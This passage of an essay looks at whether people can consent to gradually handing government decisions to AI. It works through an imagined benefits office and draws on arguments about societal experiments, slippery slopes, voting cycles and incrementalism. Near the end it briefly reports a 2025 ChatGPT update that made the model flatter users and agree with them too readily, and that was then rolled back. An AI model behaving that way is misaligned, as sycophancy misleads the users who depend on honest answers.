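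Introducing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society. An early proposal was to require the informed consent of everyone affected. Van de Poel objects that it may be impossible to identify all these people, and that requiring each person's consent would give every individual a veto, however great the benefits to everyone else. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a group representing those affected could consent for them. But requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto problem, and van de Poel doubts that a majority decision would still be informed consent.

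He therefore derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics, using three codes for research on people as a guide. The table groups these conditions and shows how they apply to the benefits office after its last step.

| Principle | Conditions | The benefits office after step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Learn by other reasonable means first; monitor; be able and willing to stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | It scaled up in stages, but may have nobody who can take over |
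| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Claimants get faster decisions, but the minister answers for rules that no person has read |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let those affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw | The legislature approved two steps, and claimants can neither influence the system nor leave it |
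| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Claimants bear most of the risk, and only AI hears their complaints |

The condition on scaling up is meant partly to let the office learn from each stage, so going slowly isn't enough to satisfy it. An office that takes six steps without finding out what each one did before taking the next gains little from taking them separately. It also has to monitor lost expertise, which is harder to count than waiting times and error rates. Every month, caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answer. This would measure both the system's errors and the caseworkers' skill, and it would help preserve that skill.

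Even when a legitimate body approves a risk, the majority may be accepting one that falls mainly on a minority. Van de Poel includes the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice partly to prevent this. Most voters in the imagined country will never claim disability benefits, so the legislature's approval is weak evidence that claimants find the risk acceptable.

The timing of approval is also a problem. Van de Poel cites David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, it may be too entrenched to change easily. People may therefore have the best information for deciding whether to consent when it is hardest to refuse.

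For Van de Poel, stronger moral reasons can override any of the conditions, so a minister could argue that ending a backlog justifies some loss of flexibility. This is sensible for a single decision, but over a series of decisions, ministers could set aside one condition after another, each time for a good reason. They should be most reluctant to give up the ability to stop, because people need it to correct mistakes about everything else.

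### Nowhere to withdraw to

A volunteer in a drug trial can stop taking the pills, but someone who dislikes society's experiment with AI and refuses to use it will still apply to employers and live under governments that use it. Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who never had to agree to anything. It calls for a society-wide conversation about what future people want. That would help people understand what is at stake, but it wouldn't let the pedestrian opt out.

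Van de Poel rejects individual consent because it gives everyone a veto, but he requires that people can withdraw. These positions are compatible as long as one person can leave without stopping the experiment for everybody else. A claimant who asks for a human caseworker, for example, doesn't prevent others from using the AI. But if a country's officials no longer know how to govern without AI, nobody can withdraw alone. The only way out would be to change how the whole country is governed, and if each person had a right to that, everyone would have a veto again.

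Pozen and Levinson (2026, Columbia Law Review) divide legal responses to such problems into those that shore up consent and those that accommodate its failure. A human-run alternative would shore up consent, provided that people can really use it. If the AI takes a day and the caseworker takes six months, hardly anyone who needs money for rent can choose the caseworker. The alternative also needs secure funding. Otherwise, if few people choose it in an ordinary year, it could be discontinued, as the passenger railway to Ithaca was.

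Compensation is one response to harm that people could not knowingly consent to. It could repay a claimant for money wrongly withheld, but it helps less when someone has lost a home, and it cannot help a public that has lost its influence over the people who would have to pay. For that last loss, the closest substitute for a right to withdraw is a shared power to stop the delegation and reverse it. This protects each person less than the right to withdraw protects a volunteer in a drug trial, because each person has only one vote on whether to use it.

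### Choices that change people's values

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Becoming a parent is Paul's best-known example. People without children can't fully know what it will be like for them, and they may later judge the decision by values they don't yet have. Their present values may lead them to choose a life that their future self would reject. To rely on their future values instead, they have to guess what those will be and explain why they should count already.

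Delegation to AI could change people's values in a similar way. People who grow up with fast and accurate automated decisions may see no point in explaining themselves to a caseworker. By their values, the six-step office would have lost nothing important, though many people today would disagree. Neither group is right merely because of when it lives.

A post about abortion on a BMJ blog replies that if transformative experiences undermined autonomy, almost no major life decision would be autonomous. Continuing a pregnancy can change a person as much as ending one. The law requires that patients be told the medical risks and reasonable alternatives and choose voluntarily, but not that they predict how their values will change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers also think consent remains valid if people know how poorly they understand what is coming and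 choose it anyway.

This argument is convincing for individuals. New parents consented to having a child, even though they couldn't know what it would be like. But they were mainly risking a change in their own values, while a legislature that automates public life also shapes the values of people who had no vote, including children. The legislature can't avoid this by refusing AI, since growing up with human caseworkers shapes children's values too.

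A legislature can leave the next generation able to choose differently by keeping some human hearings. People who come to see the hearings as pointless can quickly abolish them, but if the legislature abolishes them now, there may be nobody left who can hold them if people want them back. Keeping the hearings would cost money, some of which might otherwise have gone to claimants.

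## When one step makes the next more likely: slippery slopes and majority votes

Some people would oppose even the first step in the imagined benefits office, which is to have AI draft letters for staff to edit. They might not object to the letters themselves, but fear that this step will lead the office to let AI decide claims. This is a slippery-slope argument. One step can make another more likely even if every voter knows exactly what they want and never changes their mind, so only some slippery-slope arguments are fallacies, though people often dismiss them as such.

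### What the argument has to show

A logical slippery-slope argument claims that accepting the reason for one step commits people to accepting another. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey article in the journal Philosophy Compass, gives John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia as an example. Keown argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request must think the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing patients who can't say what they want. Answering him requires a relevant difference between the cases, and the patient's request is an obvious candidate. Another logical version relies on vagueness, as in the paradox of the heap, and philosophers widely agree that it is invalid.

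A causal argument is a prediction that one step will lead to another. Someone can make it while admitting that drafting a letter is nothing like deciding a claim. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. Even if you can draw a line between the two decisions, the risk depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw it in the same place.

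A good causal argument therefore needs a mechanism, some idea of the probability, and an end bad enough to outweigh the benefit of the first step. Let G be that benefit and D the badness of the end. Let p₁ be the probability of reaching the end if people take the first step, and p₀ the probability if they don't. Leaving other consequences aside, the first step is worth refusing only if

(p₁ − p₀) × D > G

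If the end is ten times as bad as the first step is good, the step is worth refusing only if it raises the probability of that end by more than ten percentage points. People tend to forget p₀, the probability of reaching the end without the step. If a government is going to automate benefits anyway, stopping one office from using AI for its letters won't prevent it.

A slippery slope argument needs more than a terrible outcome. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, points out that nobody would refuse to educate the poor for fear of a nuclear meltdown, because nobody has any reason to think education makes a meltdown more likely.

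A slippery slope argument also requires the end to be bad, and people sometimes misjudge this. In 1999 Vermont's Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, and its reasons included earlier state laws on gay adoption and discrimination. As Volokh recounts, some people had dismissed the idea that a hate-crime law could lead to gay marriage as "arrant nonsense". The court might have ruled the same way without those laws, but if they helped bring about the ruling, many people are glad they did. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if future generations will find something acceptable, this is some evidence that it is acceptable. Like consent given afterwards, that evidence is weaker if AI has helped to shape people's opinions.

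### Long chains

In the benefits office, five more steps separate the letters from the eligibility rules that AI proposes. If each of them has an 80 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of going all the way is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even if every link is likely to hold, the chain may well break somewhere. If each of five links has a 90 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 59 percent chance of holding. If each link's chance is 50 percent, the whole chain's chance falls to 3 percent.

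This is a good reason to distrust confident stories about where AI will take us, but it can also lead us to dismiss them too easily. Each link may be stronger than the last, as people who fear a slippery slope expect. If the first link has a 60 percent chance and the next four have 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, the chance of reaching the end is 29 percent. If all five had a 60 percent chance, it would be 8 percent.

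Supporters of a failed proposal can also bring it back. Suppose a plan to let AI hear appeals has a 30 percent chance of passing in any one year. If its supporters try every year for five years, and one year's vote doesn't affect the next, the plan has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once. If the result is hard to undo, opponents have to defeat the plan every time to keep AI from hearing appeals.

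### How one decision changes the next

Volokh describes several ways one decision can make another more likely. His main examples come from American arguments about guns, drugs and surveillance, but most of the mechanisms apply quite easily to AI.

The first decision may make the second one cheaper. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras on their streets, another 20 percent want cameras only if the police soon wipe the tapes and don't use face recognition, and the other 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. In each group that wants cameras, 30 percent think they cost too much. If the full system is proposed at the start, it gets 42 percent of the vote and fails. Simple cameras get 56 percent and pass. Once the city has paid for them, the cost is no longer an objection, and the full system passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only simple cameras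 have helped bring about the outcome they liked least.

Before AI can recommend decisions, the benefits office might have to scan its old files and rewrite its rules in a form software can apply. After that, letting AI decide the simple claims costs almost nothing more. Volokh suggests that opponents of face recognition could insist on cameras that don't work with it. Similarly, people who want AI only to recommend decisions could insist on a system that can't issue them.

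Claims about equality can have the same effect. Volokh imagines a state that gives parents vouchers for secular private schools but not religious ones. Some voters would rather have no vouchers, but think that leaving out religious schools is worse than including them. If a change needs 55 percent of the vote, vouchers for all private schools would fail at the start, with only 50 percent. But vouchers for secular schools pass with 60 percent, and extending them to religious schools then passes with 60 percent as well. In the benefits office, someone with a simple claim might get an answer from AI within a day, while a disabled person with a complicated history waits two months for a caseworker. A legislator who never wanted AI to decide anything might find this unfair enough to vote for AI to decide every claim.

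Some laws create a need for enforcement. Volokh's example is a voter who would rather keep marijuana legal but thinks a ban everyone ignores is worse than a strictly enforced one. Once there is a ban, this voter supports harsh policing. Similarly, if an office lets AI decide simple claims, applicants may learn which answers get approved. Even legislators who opposed the automation might then let a second AI system search applicants' bank records, because they dislike automation less than a system that anyone can cheat.

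In the examples so far, nobody has had to change their mind, but a first step can also change people's attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dials without a warrant. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people mostly argued about whether the internet was like the telephone, and few asked whether the earlier ruling had been right. Volokh thinks this can be reasonable, because people who have no time to study a question can take the law as evidence of what is right. He expects the effect to be greater on complicated subjects that few people feel strongly about, and benefits processing is surely one. Voters who hear that AI decides claims may assume that experts have checked it, and so see no problem with AI hearing appeals.

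People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. If unemployment falls in the year AI arrives, the backlog will shrink even without AI, but AI may get the credit.

Other changes are too small for most people to care about. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which hardly anyone owns. Most people would leave the matter to those who feel strongly, and journalists would have little interest in the sixth or seventh law in a series. An office could likewise let AI approve payments up to a limit that rises by 5 percent a year. Nobody would campaign against that, but after 30 years the limit would be more than four times as high.

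Finally, a victory can create political momentum. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters expected further laws to follow because the National Rifle Association had lost. Legislators can't measure how many votes a lobby controls, so they guess its strength from whether it wins. If a caseworkers' union fights the automation of simple claims and loses, legislators who sided with it out of fear may not side with it next time.

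Volokh separately considers a group's actual strength, which a decision can also change. Suppose half of voters own handguns, 80 percent of owners oppose a ban, and 75 percent of non-owners support one. The ban loses 52.5 to 47.5 percent. If stricter rules on buying guns gradually reduce owners to 40 percent of voters, the ban wins 53 to 47, even though neither group has changed its views. Similarly, when an office stops hiring caseworkers, fewer people have a personal reason to defend human decisions.

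Volokh's percentages are invented, and he says empirical research on the subject is badly needed but hard to do. He also doesn't think every mechanism applies in every case. When he examines the mechanisms by which gun registration might lead to confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible, and both work by making confiscation easier to carry out.

### Reasons that reach further than intended

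Officials usually have to justify what they do, and a justification can persist after the decision it supported. The main idea of Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* is that people who accept one argument become more likely to accept another, and with it another decision.

The benefits office shows how this could happen. The legislature let AI decide every claim because the system had made fewer errors than the staff. But if that is a good reason to let AI decide, it also seems to be a reason not to let a person overrule it on appeal. The legislature could have given a narrower reason, that AI makes fewer errors and people will catch most of those it does make. This would support human appeals, but people tend to forget such qualifications. In the telephone case, the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that callers knew the phone company kept records of the numbers they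 dialled. Volokh observes that two decades later this part of the reasoning, which didn't fit the internet, had disappeared from the debate.

Precedents can also stretch a justification little by little, much as in the paradox of the heap. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for acting and 0 the clearest case against. If two cases are less than 0.1 apart, officials treat them alike. They act in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it is similar, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1.

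Sympathy can start such a series. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who want to make an exception for a person in trouble but don't want to seem to ignore the rules. The first judge to make an exception risks their reputation. Later judges risk less because they can cite the earlier exceptions, so the courts may end up making more exceptions than most judges think wise. A manager at the benefits office might let AI decide a difficult claim because the claimant will lose her home if she has to wait for a caseworker. It would be hard to blame the manager, and the next manager would struggle to refuse someone in nearly the same position.

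### A majority for every step

Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs and three options: no delegation (0); partial delegation (A), where AI decides only simple claims; and full delegation (B), where AI decides all claims.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | B | A | 0 | The more AI decides, the better |
| Moderates | A | 0 | B | AI should decide simple claims but not hard ones |
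| Sceptics | 0 | B | A | People should decide, but a mixed system is unfair and expensive |

The legislature first votes on moving from 0 to A. Enthusiasts and moderates vote for it, so it passes by two to one. Later the legislature votes on moving from A to B. Enthusiasts and sceptics vote for it, and it passes by the same margin. But if the legislature had voted on moving directly from 0 to B, moderates and sceptics would have rejected it, also by two to one.

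Nobody has voted against their own preferences or changed their mind. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it arises here because the sceptics' second choice is the opposite extreme, full delegation. If they preferred partial to full delegation, the legislature would stop at A, because the moderates could pass A with the enthusiasts' votes and then block full delegation with the sceptics' votes. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely if everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

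At B, a majority would rather be back at 0, but as Rizzo and Whitman remark, it is easier to fall down such a slope than to climb back up. The legislature could return, but it would usually lose something by doing so. Let W be the situation in which people decide every claim again but the office still has to pay a fee for cancelling its AI contract. If the fee is modest, moderates and sceptics will vote to move from B to W. Three majority votes will then have taken the legislature from 0 to W, although every member prefers 0 to W. If the fee is high enough, or if the office can't find caseworkers to hire, one of these blocs will prefer B to W, and the legislature will stay at B.

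The blocs don't have to be equal in size. Rizzo and Whitman give an example about welfare and immigration in which two groups each have 49 percent of voters and a third has 2 percent, with the same pattern of preferences as the three blocs. Each step passes with 51 percent, but 98 percent prefer the original situation to the final one.

Moderates who expect A to lead to B can vote against A and keep 0, their second choice. The legislature then rejects partial delegation even though two-thirds of its members prefer it to none. Volokh calls this the slippery-slope inefficiency. Enthusiasts and moderates would both be better off if they could agree on A and reliably rule out B. But the enthusiasts would want to break the agreement as soon as they had A, so Volokh suggests constitutional limits that a simple majority can't remove.

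### Any result by majority vote

Legislators don't need preferences as odd-looking as the sceptics' for this problem to arise, because legislatures rarely decide only one thing at a time. They might have to decide both what share of claims AI handles and how much to spend on checking its work. Suppose each legislator has a favourite combination and likes others less the further they are from it. If only one question were open, the middle legislator's favourite would beat every alternative, but with two open, usually no combination beats all the others.

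*Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains that McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if no policy is unbeatable, all possible policies belong to one cycle, so a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The result doesn't require odd preferences like the sceptics'. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to a much wider range of preferences, as long as they are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at a policy that everybody likes less than some alternative, just as all three blocs like W less than 0.

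Whoever decides what the legislature votes on, and in what order, therefore has a lot of power. *Agenda manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that it is "pretty much always possible" to steer a committee in this way. That is true in the model, where voters compare each proposal only with the current policy and don't consider what will come next. The person who sets the agenda also has to know what everyone wants and be free to propose anything, for as many rounds as it takes. McKelvey's theorem shows that a strange chain of votes is possible, but not that it is likely. Real legislators look ahead, get tired and remember who has manipulated them before. It is also generally easier to find a majority for moving towards the middle of what voters want than away from it.

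One proposed remedy is to vote on a single question at a time. Course notes on *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (2016) present this as Kenneth Shepsle's response to McKelvey. Voting this way can stop the endless cycling, because each question then has a middle position that can win. This favours deciding steps separately, but it doesn't help when people would accept either of two steps but not both, such as letting AI decide claims and letting it hear appeals.

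### Why many people distrust these arguments

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar whom Rizzo and Whitman quote, noted that anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument concedes that the case at hand is "facially innocuous". They are asking people to give up something good because of a prediction, and they should have some evidence for it. In the benefits office, claimants would keep getting their letters late to lower the chance that AI hears appeals many years later. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* also quotes Schauer as saying that so many of these arguments are exaggerated that experts find it easy to sneer at all of them.

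Slippery slope arguments have also been used to defend racism. LaFollette cites an American preacher who argued in 1846 against freeing slaves because a black man might then become a governor. Growing up in Nashville, LaFollette heard similar arguments against letting black people sit at the front of the bus. The people who made these arguments were right that small changes can lead to bigger ones, but horribly wrong about which changes were bad. LaFollette would rather people drop slippery slope arguments and present their evidence about what a policy will cause. That seems sensible, though such evidence often includes a good account of how one step leads to the next.

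In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. He starts from the claim that slippery slopes exist because people are bad at making distinctions and keeping to them. If so, people will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. Those who allow themselves the good ones will end up using the bad ones too, so they had better not use any. This is a causal prediction and needs the same support as any other. People who have to name a mechanism and estimate a probability may well be better at telling good arguments from bad than people who just say "slippery slope". Giving up these arguments would also mean giving up warnings about slopes that are real.

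The most practical objection is that one step often doesn't lead to the next. Volokh notes that societies have police forces and some restrictions on speech, although either could in principle lead to tyranny. Speed limits are as arbitrary as voting ages, but a limit of 30 miles per hour doesn't gradually rise to 100. Even when a later step follows, the first may not have caused it. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that rules on cigarette machines were a slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the official's commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants. But attitudes to smoking were changing anyway, and the commission might have banned it without first regulating the machines.

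The people who would have to stop later may not be the people deciding now. Volokh gives roughly this answer, as do Rizzo and Whitman, to the view that we can always stop later if we need to. In the imagined legislature, the moderates want to stop at A but can't, because the other two blocs outvote them.

### What the majorities agreed to

The moderates lost a fair vote, and collective consent is supposed to bind people who lose, so each decision in the example may be legitimate. But someone who defends full delegation by saying that the legislature approved every step claims more than the votes show, because the two majorities contained different people. Only the enthusiasts, a third of the legislature, voted for both steps, and in Rizzo and Whitman's version only 2 percent of voters would have done so.

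Opponents of full delegation can't claim the will of the majority either. Most members prefer 0 to B, but most also prefer A to 0. Whichever of the three arrangements the legislature has, a majority would prefer one of the others. If an arrangement were legitimate only when no alternative could beat it in a vote, none of them would be legitimate, not even the office run entirely by people.

How the legislature got where it is therefore matters a great deal. If an enthusiastic minister chose the order of the votes and kept quiet about the second one, the moderates have a serious complaint. Their complaint is weaker if they knew a vote on full delegation was coming and supported partial delegation anyway. An extra vote comparing B directly with 0 would show everyone that most members still preferred the original office, though it wouldn't reveal what the majority "really" wants, because in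 a cycle there is no such thing.

Without that extra vote, the record would be misleading because it would show two-thirds of the legislature voting for full delegation, although half of those members had wanted no delegation.

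## The case for deciding step by step

The legislature could have avoided this confusion by designing the finished office at the start and voting on it once. Charles Lindblom, an American economist and political scientist, thought governments are bad at making such plans and usually do better without them. His article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) is the classic defence of incrementalism, the practice of making policy by small changes and correcting them as results come in.

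### Muddling through

Lindblom described an ideal "root" method, in which officials rank everything they value, list every policy that might serve those values, work out the consequences and pick the best. He thought hardly anyone could do this for a complicated problem. Officials instead use a "branch" method of "successive limited comparisons". They look at a few options close to what they already do, choose one, see what happens and choose again.

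*"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah course page comparing the two methods, points out that officials who use the branch method neglect important outcomes, alternative policies and some of the values at stake. Lindblom accepted this but replied that nobody can consider everything, so the root method also leaves things out, but by accident. Officials who make small changes at least know something about what they are choosing, since the new policy resembles the old one.

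People also choose their goals and their means together. If you ask the head of claims how many extra errors she would accept to shorten the wait by a week, she probably can't say. But if you show her two proposals, one faster and one more accurate, she can pick one. She learns how she weighs speed against accuracy only by making that choice.

For Lindblom, the usual test of a good policy is that people agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for. In the 1950s, liberals and conservatives in Congress could vote for the same bill to extend old-age insurance, because liberals wanted to strengthen the government's welfare programmes and conservatives wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* connects this idea with the American pragmatists, who also distrusted attempts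 to define values in the abstract.

No single agency has to look after every value if other people look after the ones it neglects. "Almost every interest has its watchdog", Lindblom wrote of the United States, in a passage that a blog reposted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012). For example, no part of the American government had an overall policy on the distribution of income, but one emerged as farm groups, unions, school boards and tax authorities adjusted to each other. Watchdogs can repair damage or prevent it, and small changes are easier for them to anticipate. Lindblom didn't claim that every watchdog is strong enough, and he admitted that an agency might destroy something valuable before anyone could step in. In the imagined benefits office, the finance ministry watches the budget and a union watches the caseworkers' jobs, but it is less obvious who protects claimants.

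Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. Lindblom's full strategy has almost disappeared, although parts of it, such as searching close to the current solution and adapting repeatedly, thrive in computer science. But *Lindblom's lament* remarks that comprehensive planning was never a serious alternative, except to some academic economists. Showing that it is impossible is therefore weaker support for deciding step by step than it seems. The more realistic alternative to Lindblom's official is someone who also takes small steps but has some idea of where they lead.

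Critics accused Lindblom of favouring the status quo. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he answered that a rapid series of small changes can transform a society faster than an occasional big one. Radix UK's *Towards a policy of Radical Incrementalism* also distinguishes its approach from conservative incrementalism, which is meant to keep things as they are. Lindblom thought small steps could even "smuggle" important changes into a political system. "Incremental changes add up; often more happens than meets the eye", he wrote, as quoted in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011). He considered this an advantage, whereas people who worry about gradual disempowerment raise much the same point about AI as a concern.

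The same article says that policies resulting from many groups adjusting to each other are "better described as happening than as decided upon". This complicates any attempt to turn incrementalism into a theory of consent, because it is hard to say who agreed to a policy that just happened.

### Fixing one institution at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper had defended small reforms for a more political reason. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted "utopian engineering", in which reformers rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal engineering", in which they look for the worst evils and try to reduce them. People can usually agree that hunger is bad, even if they disagree about the ideal society.

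Popper also argued that people learn more from piecemeal reforms. If a government changes one institution and things get worse, it has a fair idea why, whereas after changing everything at once it can't tell which change did the damage. A government that is rebuilding society also has to ignore or suppress many complaints, since a project that size always upsets somebody, and so it misses the ones that would have revealed a real mistake.

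Popper's piecemeal engineering allowed for bold reforms, as long as people had the experience to handle them. But he insisted that people be able to remove a bad government without bloodshed. By that standard, the size of a step matters less than whether people can still remove whoever took it.

### The most consent that politics can offer

Lindblom's and Popper's arguments, though not mainly about consent, support a good answer to the complaint that nobody agreed to the end state. Suppose the legislature had voted on the six-step office before taking the first step. Nobody would have known how accurate the AI would become, how long the queue for appeals would grow or what a hearing without a human would be like. Legislators who voted yes would have been approving something they could barely imagine. At each actual step, however, they could compare a definite proposal with a working office.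 Repeated agreement to small changes that people can correct may therefore be the most consent possible in politics.

Many institutions that people value grew step by step. Nobody approved the modern benefits system as a whole before it existed. In the reposted passage, Lindblom describes how American parties gradually came to accept, between the early 1930s and the Employment Act of 1946, that government should support the unemployed.

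Refusing to take any steps until we agree on where they lead is also a choice, and it can harm many people. Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a day, and caseworkers get 5 percent of them wrong where AI would get 3 percent wrong. Working without AI then causes 20 more mistakes a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the legislature spends four years debating the ideal office, it allows 20,000 avoidable mistakes, and nobody asked those claimants to consent to the delay. These figures are invented, and a real comparison would also have to count the new kinds of harm that AI might cause.

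This is a strong case against demanding detailed agreement in advance, but people can rule out some futures without knowing in detail what will happen. Someone who has no idea what job they will have in twenty years can still refuse to become anyone's slave. Legislators in the first year couldn't have described the office fifteen years later, but they could have agreed that claimants should always be able to appeal to a person. They could also have changed their minds later, but they would have had to do so openly.

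The argument also depends on people being able to correct the changes. If they can't, each step they agree to reduces their ability to disagree later, which makes repeated agreement much less valuable as consent.

### Slow adoption and early release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a broadly incrementalist view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity and the internet count as "normal" in their sense because, although they changed most of life, they did so over decades and remained under human control.

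Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast people put it to use. Factory owners took around forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which gives everyone more time to learn.

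The two also recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to detect failures, limit the damage and recover. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of those companies could then affect everyone. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Rapid progress in what AI can do doesn't refute the argument that people adopt it slowly. But a single office can adopt it much faster than the economy as a whole. The benefits office could take its six steps in six years while a nearby hospital was still testing its first system. Doctors also noticed that Epic's tool missed patients who were obviously ill, but an office that loses its experienced caseworkers may not notice a problem until it needs them.

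AI developers have their own version of the argument, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable systems and learns from how people use them. In 2019, it released its language model GPT-2 in stages from February to November because it was worried about misuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual release gives people time to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, make rules and work out together what they want while less is at stake. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI added that it no longer expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive in a single leap. It now sees a continuous series of systems, and says it can learn from each how to make the next one safe.

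Deciding step by step sometimes works well. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. People complained, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. It later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch. They could object but not stop the release, and OpenAI went ahead because the update did well in other tests, including a trial with users.

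OpenAI could reverse this mistake quickly because it still had the previous version of the model. An office that has let its caseworkers go can't bring them back as easily. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in releasing it early, which is a reason not to let them be the only judges of the argument for doing so, even if it is right. Early release may help people find out what they want, but it gives those who can't opt out, such as claimants, no way to decide.

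### Inertia, drift and lock-in

Lindblom's early critics mostly complained that small steps would change too little. In 1964, the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror asked whether muddling through was a science or just inertia. He argued that it works only when present policies are fairly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise, experience of the last policy is a poor guide to the next.

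Inertia can keep an office automating, because the office may go on delegating simply because it delegated last year. Dror's last condition is the hardest to meet here, because AI changes so quickly. Officials who have supervised a program that drafts letters have learned very little about a system that hears appeals. The next step may look small on an organisation chart even when officials have little experience to help them predict its effects.

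Dror (1969) warns in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking* that improvements may have no effect on the wider system unless they reach a critical threshold. This is a good warning about small safeguards. Suppose the office worries about its AI and appoints one person to review all 1,000 decisions a day. That person would have about 29 seconds for each decision in an eight-hour day without breaks.

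The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that small steps without a wider view could easily go round in circles. He also pointed out that the groups that bargain over policy are not equally strong, so the result tends to favour those who already have power. In 1967 he proposed an alternative, "mixed scanning", which he compared to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and one that zooms in on whatever looks important. Policymakers would make a few fundamental decisions after a broad review and proceed by small steps in between. Etzioni accepted muddling through in ordinary times but considered it folly in an emergency. At the start of the Korean War, for example, the United States had to double the share of its economy that went to defence within a year.

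The benefits office could use mixed scanning with little effort. Every few years, the legislature would compare the whole office with what it was at the start, and ask claimants and former caseworkers what had changed. Lindblom might not have objected. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he made it clear over time that small steps and broader analysis can support each other, and if incrementalism always includes some of both, it differs little from Etzioni's proposal.

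A broad review wouldn't help much if the reviewers had no real power to change direction. *Introduction Modernization and its Political Consequences* suggests that current ways of making policy may be so closely tied to modernisation that they leave citizens powerless over it. This is speculative, but a legislature that relied on AI to review AI would be a clear example.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues against the hope that people can always put things right later. It is the source of the dilemma van de Poel cites, that people learn a technology's effects only once the technology is hard to change. One of Collingridge's cases is leaded petrol, which came into use in the 1920s. Oil companies built refineries around it and carmakers designed engines for it, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Ignorance was not the only problem,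 because some doctors had warned of lead poisoning from the beginning.

Even small changes can be hard to undo. Lindblom gave the example of a traffic engineer who introduces one-way streets to deal with congestion. *Assessing incrementalism* objects that decisions like this soon gain passionate supporters, who must be defeated before the decision can be reversed. It also points out a tension in Lindblom's case for small steps, which he recommends both because they are easy to reverse and because they add up to major change. In practice, each further step usually makes it harder to go back.

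Collingridge didn't conclude that people should stop experimenting or try to predict everything. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to correct. Delay matters so much because people keep taking steps while they wait. If the harm from a step takes L years to appear, and an office takes a new step every s years, the number of further steps it takes before it learns about the first is roughly

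L / s

If lost expertise takes five years to become obvious and the office takes one step a year, it will learn what the first step did to its staff at about the time it takes the sixth. If it took a step every five years, it would learn this at about the time it took the second. However, slowing down also has drawbacks for claimants.

### How the six steps compare

These criticisms are compatible with Lindblom's view if we treat them as conditions for deciding step by step. The approach works well when feedback arrives in time, when people can in practice undo a step, and when those who would object keep the power to do so. The University of Utah's course page similarly advises policymakers to build in review points and keep future options open. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, also argues that the logic of muddling through itself implies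 conditions under which it becomes less useful.

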